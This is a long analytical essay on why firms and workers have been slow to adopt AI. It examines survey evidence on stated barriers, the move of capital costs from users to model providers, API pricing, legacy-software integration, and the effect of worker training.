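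However, McKinsey put the question only to the 1,646 people whose organisations were already testing or using AI, so their answers describe the problems of adopters rather than what stops other firms from using it. More than a third of these respondents worked in finance, high tech or telecoms. The list of twelve barriers also left out the price of AI and regulation, so neither could have ranked first. The results do suggest that a firm's problems change as it becomes more digitised. Respondents at the most digitised companies were less likely than others to cite the lack of an AI strategy (27% compared with 46%), but 41% of them still cited a lack of talent.

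MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group surveyed executives in 2017 and 2018. *Artificial Intelligence in Business Gets Real* (Ransbotham, Gerbert and colleagues, 2018) used the second survey to sort 3,076 executives' organisations by how much AI they had adopted and how well they understood it. Just under a fifth were "Pioneers", which ranked high on both measures, about the same share as in 2017. "Passives" had adopted little AI and understood little about it, so their answers are weak evidence of what would go wrong if they tried it. Early successes typically began when a manager who knew about AI spotted a problem it could solve. A firm without such a manager might never see a use for it.

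The firms in the Census Bureau's 2019 Annual Business Survey were much more typical. The survey sampled over 300,000 firms and asked both users and non-users what had limited their use of five technologies, including AI, between 2016 and 2018. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that 49% of firms without AI said it was not applicable to their business, and 41% said nothing had limited their use of it. Only 7% said it was too expensive, while about 1% cited a lack of talent and about 1% cited laws or regulations.

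Firms that did use AI reported more obstacles. Among them, 17% named cost, 10% said the technology was not mature, 6% named a lack of talent and 4% named laws. This is probably because firms discover most of these problems only when they try to use the technology. So even when AI usually meant a custom machine-learning project, the firms reporting the barriers in the friction arguments were mainly those already using AI.

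### What they said after ChatGPT

The Bureau has since added questions about AI to BTOS twice. The first supplement ran from December 2023 to February 2024. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80.9% of firms that did not expect to use AI within six months said AI was not applicable. The next most common answers were a lack of knowledge about what AI can do (7.3%) and concerns about privacy or security (6.6%). Fewer firms cited cost (4.1%), a lack of skilled workers (2.9%) or laws (1.2%).

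The jump from 49% to 81% reflects a difference in the answers the surveys offered, not a decline in AI's usefulness to firms. The 2019 survey let firms answer that nothing had held them back, an option BTOS did not offer. Excluding the firms that chose it, more than four-fifths of non-users in 2019 called AI not applicable, much as in 2024.

The second supplement ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and drew about 117,000 responses. Nationally, the share answering "not applicable" fell to about 62%. North Carolina's figures include the other reasons, and the state's rates of use and planned use are within about one percentage point of the national ones, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. In Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, 63% of firms with no plans to use AI said it was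 not applicable. Roughly 22% cited a lack of knowledge, roughly 22% cited concerns about privacy or security, 7% cited cost, and 6% cited a lack of skilled workers.

Fewer firms qualified for the question the second time because more were using AI or expected to. About 71% of US firms had no plans to use it in early 2024, compared with 56% two years later. The share of *all* firms that called AI not applicable fell from about 57% (0.71 × 0.81) to 35% (0.56 × 0.62). If North Carolina is typical, the share of all firms naming a lack of knowledge more than doubled, from 5% to 12%, and the share naming privacy rose by about as much. The share naming cost rose only from 3% to 4%.

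Part of this change comes from the Bureau's switch to asking about all business functions. The switch also applied to the supplement, according to the Census Bureau's request for approval, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025). A plumber who sees no role for AI in mending pipes may see one in writing quotes, and may then worry about protecting customers' details. But owners' views have probably changed too. An owner who has tried a chatbot at home has less reason to think AI is irrelevant to the business, and may have a more specific reason not to use it there.

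Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 firms with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, updated in February 2026, 71% had not identified a use for AI and 60% had limited AI skills, expertise or knowledge. Far fewer cited unclear regulation (28%) or cost (23%). Eurostat's 2025 results rank the barriers differently. Markeviciute reports in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* that 10.5% of firms with 50 to 249 workers named a lack of expertise, 8.0% data protection and 7.5% unclear legal consequences. Only 2.1% said AI was not useful to them.

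| Reason | US firms not using AI, 2016–18 | US firms with no plans to use AI, 2023–24 | North Carolina firms with no plans, 2025–26 | UK firms, users included, 2025 | EU firms with 50–249 workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use for AI | 49% | 81% | 63% | 71% | 2% |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | – | 7% | 22% | 60% | 11% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 1% | 3% | 6% | – | – |
| Privacy or security | 1% | 7% | 22% | – | 8% |
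| Cost | 7% | 4% | 7% | 23% | 6% |
| Law or regulation | 1% | 1% | – | 28% | 8% |

### Why the American and European rankings differ

Eurostat collects reasons only from firms that considered using AI and then did not. The Bulgarian chamber of commerce's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* puts that group at 11.1% of EU enterprises with ten or more workers. Lack of expertise was a reason for 7.76% of all enterprises, or about 70% of the group that had considered AI and decided against it. The website AI World gives almost the same share, 70.3%.

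Markeviciute is wrong to infer from the 2% who call AI not useful that most European companies see its potential. Eurostat asks for reasons only from firms that have considered using AI, and a firm that sees no use for it would rarely get that far. The American question goes to every firm with no plans to use AI, including those whose owners have never thought about it.

Without "not applicable", the American list looks much more like the European one. Lack of knowledge and privacy concerns lead in North Carolina, as lack of expertise and data protection concerns do in Eurostat's figures, and cost ranks low in both. Law is the main exception, but the surveys worded that option differently. American firms could say that laws "prevent or restrict use of AI", while European firms could say that the legal consequences were unclear, which is much easier to agree with. Europe also has more rules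 on data and AI, so some of the gap may be real.

The British figures are all higher, partly because firms chose more answers. The percentages add up to about three reasons per firm in DSIT's survey, compared with 1.2 in the first BTOS supplement. DSIT's 60% also combines skills, expertise and knowledge in one answer, whereas BTOS separates knowing what AI can do from having skilled workers.

Ethical concerns were a significant barrier for about 18% of all firms, since 22% had such concerns and 80% of those rated them significant. By the same calculation, about 44% of firms had found no use for AI and considered that a significant barrier. DSIT's summary describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier, but this refers only to firms that had them.

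The ranking of obstacles also differs between two sets of results from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). In an earlier analysis, difficulty in identifying a use for AI was among the most common obstacles, along with cost and lack of expertise. The ONS figures for June 2026 exclude firms that said they had not tried to use AI. Of the remaining firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barriers. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, reaching 18% in firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost was a barrier for 7% to 14% of firms, depending on their size.

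### What "not applicable" can mean

Acemoglu and colleagues took the answer more or less literally. They thought AI and robots suit particular tasks that many firms don't have. This conflicts with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' expectation that machine learning would be a general-purpose technology.

Many firms seem to answer that a technology is "not applicable" to them when they have not looked into it. Half the firms without robots gave this answer about robots, and 44% of firms without cloud computing gave it about the cloud. The figures are similar even though almost any business could keep its bookings or accounts online, while a hairdresser, for example, has little use for an industrial robot. Bonney and colleagues similarly note that some firms lacking knowledge of AI may have chosen "not applicable" instead of admitting to it. When the Census Bureau tested its questions, it also found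 that some respondents, such as people in accounting, struggled to say why their company wasn't using AI.

DSIT's researchers followed their survey with 100 longer interviews, which show some of the reasons behind businesses' answers. One retailer found it "hard to really visualise" what AI would do in a shop. At another, the person who knew most about AI was not aware of the products available. A transport firm had heard only of driverless cars and expected driverless lorries to be useful later, so its complaint was about the product. A farming business already used ChatGPT in the office but found few AI tools made for farms. Others did not want AI at all because they thought customers valued personal service.

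Very few of the firms without plans thought AI would never have a role in their business, and most saw its adoption in their industry as inevitable. People who agree to an hour-long interview about AI are probably more interested in it than most. Even so, the interviews make it unlikely that "not applicable" usually means no use exists.

An owner who is unaware of a way their business could use AI faces a form of deployment friction. A haulier waiting for a driverless lorry needs the technology itself to improve, and a firm with no possible use for AI faces no barrier. The surveys don't separate these cases, so the 62% figure isn't evidence for or against the friction arguments as a whole.

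Firms that have never tried AI also can't report the barriers they would meet later. In early 2024, only about 1% of firms with no plans to use AI were using it. In Britain, 43% of firms planning to use AI named unclear regulation as a barrier, compared with 28% of all firms. If such a barrier slows firms between the first trial and regular use, a survey of non-users will largely miss it.

### What the answers support for each barrier

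Few non-users say **capital cost** keeps them from starting. About 7% of American non-users named it for 2016–2018, and about 7% of North Carolina firms without plans to use AI named it recently. If price had been the main obstacle, that share would probably have fallen, because a firm can now start with a $20 subscription. Firms that cite cost may also mean that the investment isn't worthwhile. One small British firm told DSIT's interviewers that it had the money for a system of barcoded stores but didn't think it was worth buying. Individuals rarely blame cost either. In Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI*, a survey from mid-2025, 5% of non-users cited cost, while 53% said they didn't need AI. Cost could still limit how far firms go after they start, as a higher share of early adopters, 17%, named it.

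The argument about **retraining** gets more support, but in a narrower form than the forecasters had in mind. Firms in the United States say much more often that they don't know what AI can do than that they lack skilled workers. An afternoon with a chatbot might teach them what AI can do, but it wouldn't make up for a lack of skilled workers. The European surveys don't show which of these problems their respondents meant.

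**Regulation** hardly appears in the American answers. In the first BTOS supplement, the share citing it was 1.2%, or 2.5% when Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment, so it seems to concern larger firms more. It matters more in the European results, chiefly among firms that have considered AI or plan to use it. Privacy concerns are more common in both places, and they differ somewhat from concerns about regulation because a firm may fear leaking its customers' data whether or not a law forbids it. Gallup data in Jones (2026), *Why your employees aren't using AI*, show that nearly half of workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or worry about data privacy and security. Privacy received little attention in the 2017 arguments.

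**Infrastructure** is harder to judge because the BTOS list has no option for old equipment or software. On Eurostat's list, which does, 6.4% of medium-sized firms chose incompatibility with their existing systems, slightly more than chose cost. In Britain, 29% of firms thought AI projects were too complex or too difficult to integrate and scale. Both results fit Brooks's account of factories, but neither survey included a question about whether firms were thinking of a chatbot or of AI they would have to connect to their own machines.

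**Workflow inertia** is almost impossible to detect by asking firms what is stopping them. None of the official surveys let a firm answer that it preferred to carry on as before, and few managers would choose that answer if they could. An MIT Sloan article on Kristina McElheran's research suggests that inertia and the cost of adjusting may be the biggest barriers, in line with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' argument. The closest evidence from stated reasons is McKinsey's 2018 result on functional silos, but it comes from firms that had already adopted AI or begun to test it.

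## Did infrastructure and capital costs slow adoption?

People need hardly any capital to start using a language model, because the provider has already bought the computers and trained the model. Most AI in 2017 required more capital from its users, and the change helps explain why individuals and small firms took up language models so quickly. A few technology companies now pay for the infrastructure, spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres. A firm still has to pay to make AI work with its own records and software, and AI remains rare in the parts of a business that run on physical machinery.

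### What a firm had to build in 2017

Suppose an online shop in 2017 wanted software to sort its emails into complaints, returns and questions. It first had to gather thousands of old emails and pay people to label them. It then had to hire engineers to train a model on the labeled emails, buy or rent computers, and connect the model to its mail and order systems. When the shop changed what it sold, the engineers might have to collect new examples and train the model again.

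Training the model was usually the smaller part of this work. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argued that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain. It said that a mature system built around a ready-made machine-learning package might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which gets data into and out of the package.

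Maintenance is expensive largely because a model depends on data that other people control. Sculley and colleagues imagine a company that introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its data. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions get worse even though nobody changed the model. Changing one input can also alter how the model uses all the others, so engineers can't safely improve one part at a time.

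The 5% figure is an illustration, since the paper did not measure costs across firms, and few companies ran systems as large as Google's. But much of this expense is fixed. The shop needs about the same number of engineers whether it gets a thousand emails a month or a million, which is why proponents of the capital cost argument expected small firms to fall behind.

### How the cost moved to the provider

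A company such as OpenAI trains one general model and sells access to everyone. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). The provider pays this once per model, however many customers use it.

The shop no longer has to label examples or train a model. Its staff can use an existing model through a website or phone app, or a programmer can use an API, which lets the shop's own software send text to the model and receive an answer. In each case, the computing takes place in a remote data centre.

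ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have free versions. In mid-2026, ChatGPT's Business plan cost $30 per user per month, according to Gizmodo's *How Much Does It Really Cost to Use Claude Fable*, so a firm with five office workers would pay $1,800 a year. API customers pay only for the text they send and receive.

### What a small firm pays for a defined task

A property manager might receive 2,000 emails from tenants each month and want a language model to draft every reply. Each request would contain the email and the firm's instructions, about 1,500 words together, and each draft would be 300 words. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about 0.75 English words, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The firm would therefore send 4 million tokens a month and receive 800,000.

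The table uses autumn 2026 list prices from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Pricing* and, for the newest cheap model, CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that text as output. The last column assumes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per email.

| Model | Price per million tokens in | Price per million tokens out | Monthly bill | Monthly bill with reasoning |
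|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI's cheap model) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.80 | $2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic's mid-priced model) | $2 | $10 | $16 | $56 |
| GPT-6 Astra (an OpenAI flagship) | $10 | $50 | $80 | $280 |
| GPT-4 (the June 2023 version, still on sale) | $30 | $60 | $168 | – |

Checking each draft for one minute would take an employee 33 hours a month and cost the firm more than any of these models. The bill also excludes the work of connecting the model to the firm's mailbox. Without that connection, somebody has to copy each email into a chatbot and copy the reply back.

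The gap in AI use between large and small US firms has narrowed since 2017, as expected if high entry costs had held small firms back and then fallen. The employment-weighted share of firms using AI was three times the unweighted share in 2017 and 1.8 times by the end of 2025. But the two surveys defined AI differently, and this ratio tends to fall as adoption rises, so lower costs probably explain only part of the change.

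### How fast prices have fallen

GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold reduction. The newer model was also far better than GPT-3, and on most standard tests it beat even GPT-4, which cost $30.

Researchers disagree about how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls:

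- The research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Its estimates for other milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.
- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.
- Zhang and colleagues found a fall of 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026, which makes a given ability about 3.4 times cheaper each year.

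The second estimate is lower than Epoch AI's partly because Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the price of a token by the number of tokens each model needed to finish the test. Recent models write much more before answering, so a low price per token can be misleading. They also looked mainly at the models that offered the best value at any time, and the decline was almost half as fast when they included all models. The third estimate gives more weight to models that people use more, so it is probably closest to what an ordinary customer experiences. But its data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace whose customers are mostly software developers who can switch models easily.

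Providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so customers have to switch models to get better value. GPT-4 still costs $30 per million input tokens, although far cheaper models outperform it. The average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year. They got most of the improvement through better models rather than lower bills.

Costs have fallen much less for firms that always want the best model, and may have risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models on the same tests cost three to 18 times more each year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Capital cost no longer keeps firms from using AI to draft emails, but a firm that wants the strongest model to work on hard problems all day faces a running cost that forecasters in 2017 did not discuss.

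### The bill for the data centres

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*).

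Spending rose faster than forecasters expected, and apparently faster than the companies expected too. The four largest US cloud providers had planned to spend about $325 billion in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues cite forecasts of just over $500 billion for 2026. In January 2026 the four companies' own plans totalled about $640 billion. Most of this money pays for data centres and the specialised chips inside them, though some goes on things unrelated to language models, such as Amazon's warehouses. Electricity to run the chips is a further cost.

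Providers also have to keep paying to train new models. On OpenRouter, a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in its first year, mostly because rivals release newer models. The typical model's dollar revenue barely changes over that year, because the market grows about twelvefold, but a provider that stopped training new models would still lose most of its share within months. Companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years, and some investors doubt that the chips will stay useful for that long.

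Demand for AI has kept up so far. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, describes it as strong in the results that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon reported in October 2026. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that this was because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Investors are still waiting to see when the spending will pay off.

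### How scarce computing power reaches users

Providers can ration scarce computing power by price or by limiting use, and they do both. OpenAI charges half the standard price to customers who can wait for an answer and double to those who want it faster. Anthropic limits how many requests an API customer can make, with higher limits for bigger accounts. In mid-2026, when Anthropic was about to move Claude Fable 5, then its most expensive widely available model, to a pay-as-you-go plan, Gizmodo warned people with long, complex tasks to "proceed with caution".

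Some prices have also risen. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek raised that of V4 Flash in August 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe both increases as the end of promotional pricing after customers had adopted the models. None of these practices proves a shortage. Companies also limit requests to prevent abuse, and many industries charge more for speed. Delayed releases are even harder to attribute to a lack of chips, because a company may also hold a model back to test it.

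Large bills are a more visible problem, especially for agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. At each step the model has to take in everything that has happened so far. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record, half of them written by the model. The input adds up to

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens.

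The run would cost about $42 with Claude Opus 5.5, which is priced at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Anthropic's large discount on text stored from earlier steps would reduce that to about $5. If a programmer started twenty such runs a day, the employer would still pay about $100 a day.

This helps explain why the heaviest AI spenders among Ramp's customers pay hundreds of times as much per employee as the median customer. Cost now limits how much some firms use AI far more than it limits whether they start.

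### Would the barrier return if investors stopped paying?

Prices may be low only because investors are covering the providers' losses. If so, the capital barrier has been postponed, and customers will face it when investors want a return. The end of promotional prices and the switch to metered billing for an expensive model fit this view. So does the short commercial life of each model, which gives the provider little time to recover its training costs.

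Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limits how far prices could rise. A company that hosts such a model did not pay to train it and competes with others offering the same one, so Gundlach and colleagues expect its price to stay close to the cost of computing. They used these models to separate technical progress from price competition, and estimate that better software alone cuts the cost of achieving a given test score to about a third each year. Investor subsidies can't explain that part of the decline. Future open-weight models depend on someone paying to train them, but existing ones would remain available.

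Even a large price rise would have little effect on light users. If prices rose tenfold, the property manager using GPT-6 Luna would pay $8 a month instead of 80 cents, or $28 with reasoning. At the rate of decline that Zhang and colleagues measured, the price of the same ability would be back where it started in less than two years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly argues that when models reason at length, the cost of each use can be significant at first but falls quickly for any given level of ability.

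A tenfold price rise would do more damage to subscriptions and agents. Few small firms would pay $300 a month for each employee, and providers might withdraw free versions, which would reduce access for the many people who use only those. These customers would pay more to use AI, but they still wouldn't need to hire engineers and buy computers before they could start.

The verdict on capital cost and computing power is therefore *shifted*. The expense is larger than anyone forecast in 2017, but providers and their investors bore most of it. Customers pay part of it later, when they begin to use AI heavily.

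### Company data and old software

An AI provider can supply a model, but not a firm's customer records or a connection to the program that holds them. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, a government survey of 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026, found that 41% of businesses that handled digital data used AI. Only 21% of those AI users had built it into their existing systems, even though the survey counted uses as simple as Microsoft's Copilot inside Word.

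Large firms are much further ahead in connecting AI to their systems than in using it at all:

| UK businesses that handle digital data | Use AI | Of those, have AI built into existing systems | All businesses with built-in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole traders | 40% | 18% | 7% |
| 250 or more employees | 82% | 57% | 47% |

The last column is the product of the first two. Large firms are about twice as likely as sole traders to use AI, but more than six times as likely to have built it into their systems. One would expect this if chatbots had removed the fixed cost of starting but left most of the fixed cost of integration. Sole traders may also have no system worth connecting, which would explain some of the gap.

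The remaining cost is largely the one Sculley and colleagues described, that of building and maintaining the software around the model. If the model was only a small part of a machine-learning system, making it cheap leaves most of the work to be done. Employees who paste text into a chatbot avoid the need for connecting software by moving the data by hand. That works well for one email, but not for checking 50,000 invoices against an old accounts program.

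Language models can write much of the missing code, which should reduce this cost. According to the *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 21% of large businesses used AI to draft computer code, compared with 6% to 8% of smaller ones. But when a program links two customer databases, somebody at the firm still has to know which one has the right address and which employees may see it.

Having servers on site does not seem to prevent firms from integrating AI. Large businesses were the most likely to keep data on their own premises (60%, compared with 23% of sole traders) and the most likely to have integrated AI. Many also use cloud services, and they can afford engineers to connect these to their own servers. The survey did not collect data on the age of firms' software, so it can't show whether software age makes a difference among firms of the same size.

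Firms mostly no longer face the other data problem of 2017, the need to train a model on their own examples. Only 6% of the AI users in the British survey used data to develop, train or improve AI or automated decision systems. OpenAI is winding down the service that lets customers train its models further on their own examples, and has closed it to new users.

Firms that depend on a provider's model face a newer kind of maintenance. Sculley and colleagues warned in 2015 about systems that take their input from another model, because that model's owner may change it at any time. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a version after sixteen months. A firm that has built its invoicing around one version must then move to another and check that everything still works. Some models last much longer, such as the 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI still sells.

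Company data and old software were *bypassed* as barriers to using AI, since staff can use a chatbot without touching either, but they *held up* as barriers to integrating it more deeply. The gap in integration by firm size supports the second verdict, as does the earlier British finding that 29% of firms considered AI projects too complex or too hard to integrate and scale. Neither result shows how many years these barriers have delayed deeper integration.

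### Factories compared with offices

Brooks's argument about long-lived hardware applied most directly to factories, and manufacturers do use less AI. About 30% of US finance firms reported using AI at the end of 2025, roughly two and a half times the rate in manufacturing, according to the Census figures in Allen's note. In Britain, 12% of the manufacturers that used AI had built it into their systems, compared with 39% of AI-using firms in information and communication.

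Manufacturing workers are catching up, however. In the population survey that Allen also examined, their use of generative AI rose by 14.5 percentage points in the year to November 2025, to about 40%, compared with 63% in finance. That 58% increase was the fastest growth of the five industries compared. Old machinery has not stopped people who work for manufacturers from using chatbots.

Manufacturers probably use AI mostly away from their factory machines. The old Census Bureau question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. About three-fifths of the manufacturers that counted as AI users under the Bureau's broader question would not have counted under the old one. In professional services, the share was about a third.

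Answers about particular business functions show a similar pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 52% of US firms with AI used it for sales and marketing and 45% for strategy and business development. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. These figures cover all industries, including many service firms with no production line, but they are consistent with manufacturers' sales teams using chatbots to write while their factories operate as before.

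Brooks's narrow claim predicted this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. A language model produces text, while much of the work on a factory floor consists of moving and shaping things. If a model has nothing useful to do at a lathe, replacing the lathe's controller wouldn't change that, and the limit would be the model itself. Data may also be missing. Only 12% of British manufacturers that handled digital data analysed it to learn anything new.

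To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar factories, some with modern networked machines and others with the decades-old controllers that Brooks described. Nobody has done this yet, so the verdict on physical equipment is *undecided*.

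## Did adoption have to wait for retraining and scarce specialists?

In late 2024, a survey of Danish workers in jobs well suited to chatbots found that two in five of those whose employers had done nothing to help had used them at work. Few of these workers could have built an AI system, and they had not waited for the weeks of training that forecasters in the late 2010s had expected. Training does seem to affect how much people use language models and what they get out of them, but the best evidence comes from small trials, one of which provided ten minutes of training.

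### The shortages that forecasters expected

Before 2020, people talking about an AI "skills gap" confused a shortage of specialists who could build AI with a shortage of ordinary workers who could work with it.

Estimates of the number of specialists varied widely. In December 2017, Celia Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the research institute of the Chinese internet company Tencent put the world's supply at about 300,000 people, while industry needed millions. The AI company Element AI first estimated fewer than 10,000. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, the company later searched LinkedIn for people with a PhD, coding skills and the right technical terms in their profiles, and found at most 90,000. That search would have missed engineers without a doctorate, even those who could have built a bank's loan model.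 Whatever the true number, 42% of the organisations using AI in McKinsey's 2018 survey complained of a lack of talent.

Several organisations also forecast how many ordinary workers would need retraining:

- McKinsey's *Retraining and reskilling workers in the age of automation* reports a survey from late 2017. Among about 300 executives at companies with revenues above $100 million, 62% expected to retrain or replace more than a quarter of their workforce by 2023. Only 16% felt "very prepared" for the skills gaps ahead.
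- The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) expected 54% of employees to need significant retraining by 2022, and about one in ten to need more than a year of it.
- IBM estimated in 2019 that AI would force more than 120 million workers to retrain within three years. Closing a skills gap took 36 days of training, up from three days in 2014, according to Bloomberg's *Robots Displacing Jobs Means 120 Million Workers Need Retraining*.
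- In McKinsey's *Global AI Survey*, published in November 2019, 83% of respondents expected their company to retrain at least some staff within three years because of AI, and 38% expected it to retrain more than a quarter.

Most of these figures don't describe a barrier to adoption. If a company installs AI and then retrains the clerks it no longer needs, the retraining results from adoption and doesn't delay it. The World Economic Forum described a barrier more directly when it warned that skills gaps "may significantly hamper new technology adoption". Brynjolfsson and colleagues had made a similar point about training as a complementary investment. The claim to test is that AI would be of little use to ordinary workers until they had spent weeks or months learning to work with it.

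### Instructions in ordinary language

A manager who wants a language model to sort customers' letters can type the request in ordinary language and, if the result is wrong, type what to change. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) lists how easy generative AI is to master among the reasons it would spread. People with no programming background were already using it for many tasks, although training the underlying models still took technical skill.

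This weakened both claims. Most adopters no longer need their own specialists, and nearly all office workers already have the skill they need to start, which is writing down what they want.

However, users still have to judge the answer. A language model can write a wrong contract clause as fluently as a right one. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) therefore counts checking output for accuracy, bias and relevance as part of "AI interaction competence", the skills and habits people need to use these systems effectively and reliably.

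### Workers who started on their own

Some of the best evidence on untrained use comes from Denmark. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) invited 100,000 people in 11 occupations to a survey between November 2023 and January 2024, using a digital mailbox through which the national statistics office can reach every resident. The occupations, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers, all had tasks that ChatGPT could speed up. About 18,000 people gave complete answers, which the researchers linked to official records of pay, age and work history.

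Only a year after ChatGPT's release, 41% of these workers had used it for work. The share ranged from 65% among marketing professionals to 12% among financial advisors. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that workers' own decisions had driven this growth, while many employers took no action or restricted use.

A second survey, in late 2024, covered all chatbots and asked what employers had done about them. It drew 25,000 responses from the same 11 occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared workers in the same occupation and of similar age, sex and experience:

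| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% |
| Provided training | 69% |
| Encouraged use | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was much lower, at 7% where the employer did nothing and 28% where it did all three. Some workers in the top row may have taught themselves from videos or taken a course elsewhere, but they had not waited for their employer to train them. These occupations are unusually well suited to chatbots, so the share using them would be lower in the whole workforce.

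### Use without the employer's approval

The 41% includes some workers whose employers allowed chatbots but did nothing to help, so it doesn't measure unsanctioned use. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged use, 21% said it was allowed and 6% said it was banned. The other 30% or so could report no clear policy. If workers under a ban or without a clear policy used chatbots at the same 41% rate, unsanctioned users made up about 15% of all workers in these occupations (0.36 × 0.41). The true figure is probably lower, because a ban should deter some workers and some managers without a policy know that their staff use chatbots.

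The Danish survey asked workers about both their own use and their employer's policy, which can reveal use that managers don't know about. Workers may misunderstand the policy, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that those at the same workplace mostly described it the same way. Another method is to compare separate reports from workers and firms, which earlier suggested that many Americans use AI at firms that say they don't use it. Neither method shows whether anyone is deliberately hiding their use.

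Workers have reasons to hide their chatbot use. In Denmark, bans persisted in some occupations that handle sensitive data or need high factual accuracy, such as financial advice and law, so employees who admit to using a chatbot may be admitting that they broke the rules. Workers may also want to keep the time they save. Suh and Oh found that Korean workers took much of it as leisure on the job, and telling the boss could mean being given more to do. How often workers hide their use for either reason is unknown.

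### Who did not start, and why

The first Danish survey found large gaps within occupations. A worker ten years older than a colleague was about seven percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT for work. Women were 16 points less likely than men to have used it, and still 12 points less likely than men who did the same tasks at the same workplace. Early users had also earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed.

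Many workers who did not use ChatGPT thought it would help them. They estimated that it could halve the time they spent on about a third of their tasks, yet they planned to use it within two weeks for only about 23% of those tasks. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted use. Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Women more often mentioned training, while men more often mentioned employers' restrictions and confidential data.

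It is odd that so many people wanted training for ChatGPT, since it takes ordinary sentences. Some of them may have been reluctant to try it. Among workers who had used ChatGPT and thought it could halve their time on a task, only 13% said they needed training before using it on the job. In tasks where they thought it could halve their time, 36% of people who had used it intended to do so in the next two weeks, compared with 3% of those who never had. The two groups had nearly the same views on how much time it could save, so optimism doesn't explain the difference. But people who like new tools are more likely to try them and to keep using them, so this doesn't prove that trying ChatGPT once would persuade the others to keep using it.

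Humlum and Vestergaard also ran an experiment in which they told a random group of workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do for the workers' own job tasks. These workers' beliefs changed and were still different two weeks later, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did. The researchers took this as confirmation that obstacles such as restrictions and lack of training hold people back. Habit would produce the same result, however, so the experiment is stronger evidence that information isn't enough than that those obstacles are the cause. It also suggests that firms which say they don't know what AI can do may need more than information to adopt it.

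### Does training make people use AI more?

In the Danish figures for late 2024, chatbot use was 28 points higher where employers provided only training than where they did nothing. Employers who are keen on chatbots might be more likely both to run courses and to have keen staff. The difference remained after Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for firms' age, size and productivity and for workers' detailed tasks, but official records don't show how enthusiastic a manager is. Staff who already use chatbots may also persuade their employer to offer a course. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive.

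A randomised trial avoids this problem. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, another had the option of using a language model, and a third had the same option after about ten minutes of training. The share who used the model was 26% without training and 41% with it.

So a lack of training does keep some people from using a tool they already have. But the training took ten minutes, far less than IBM's 36 days, and more than half of the trained students still didn't use the model. Even in offices, access alone often leads to irregular use. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a study of more than 7,000 workers who had an AI assistant built into their software. On average, they used it in only 41% of the weeks studied.

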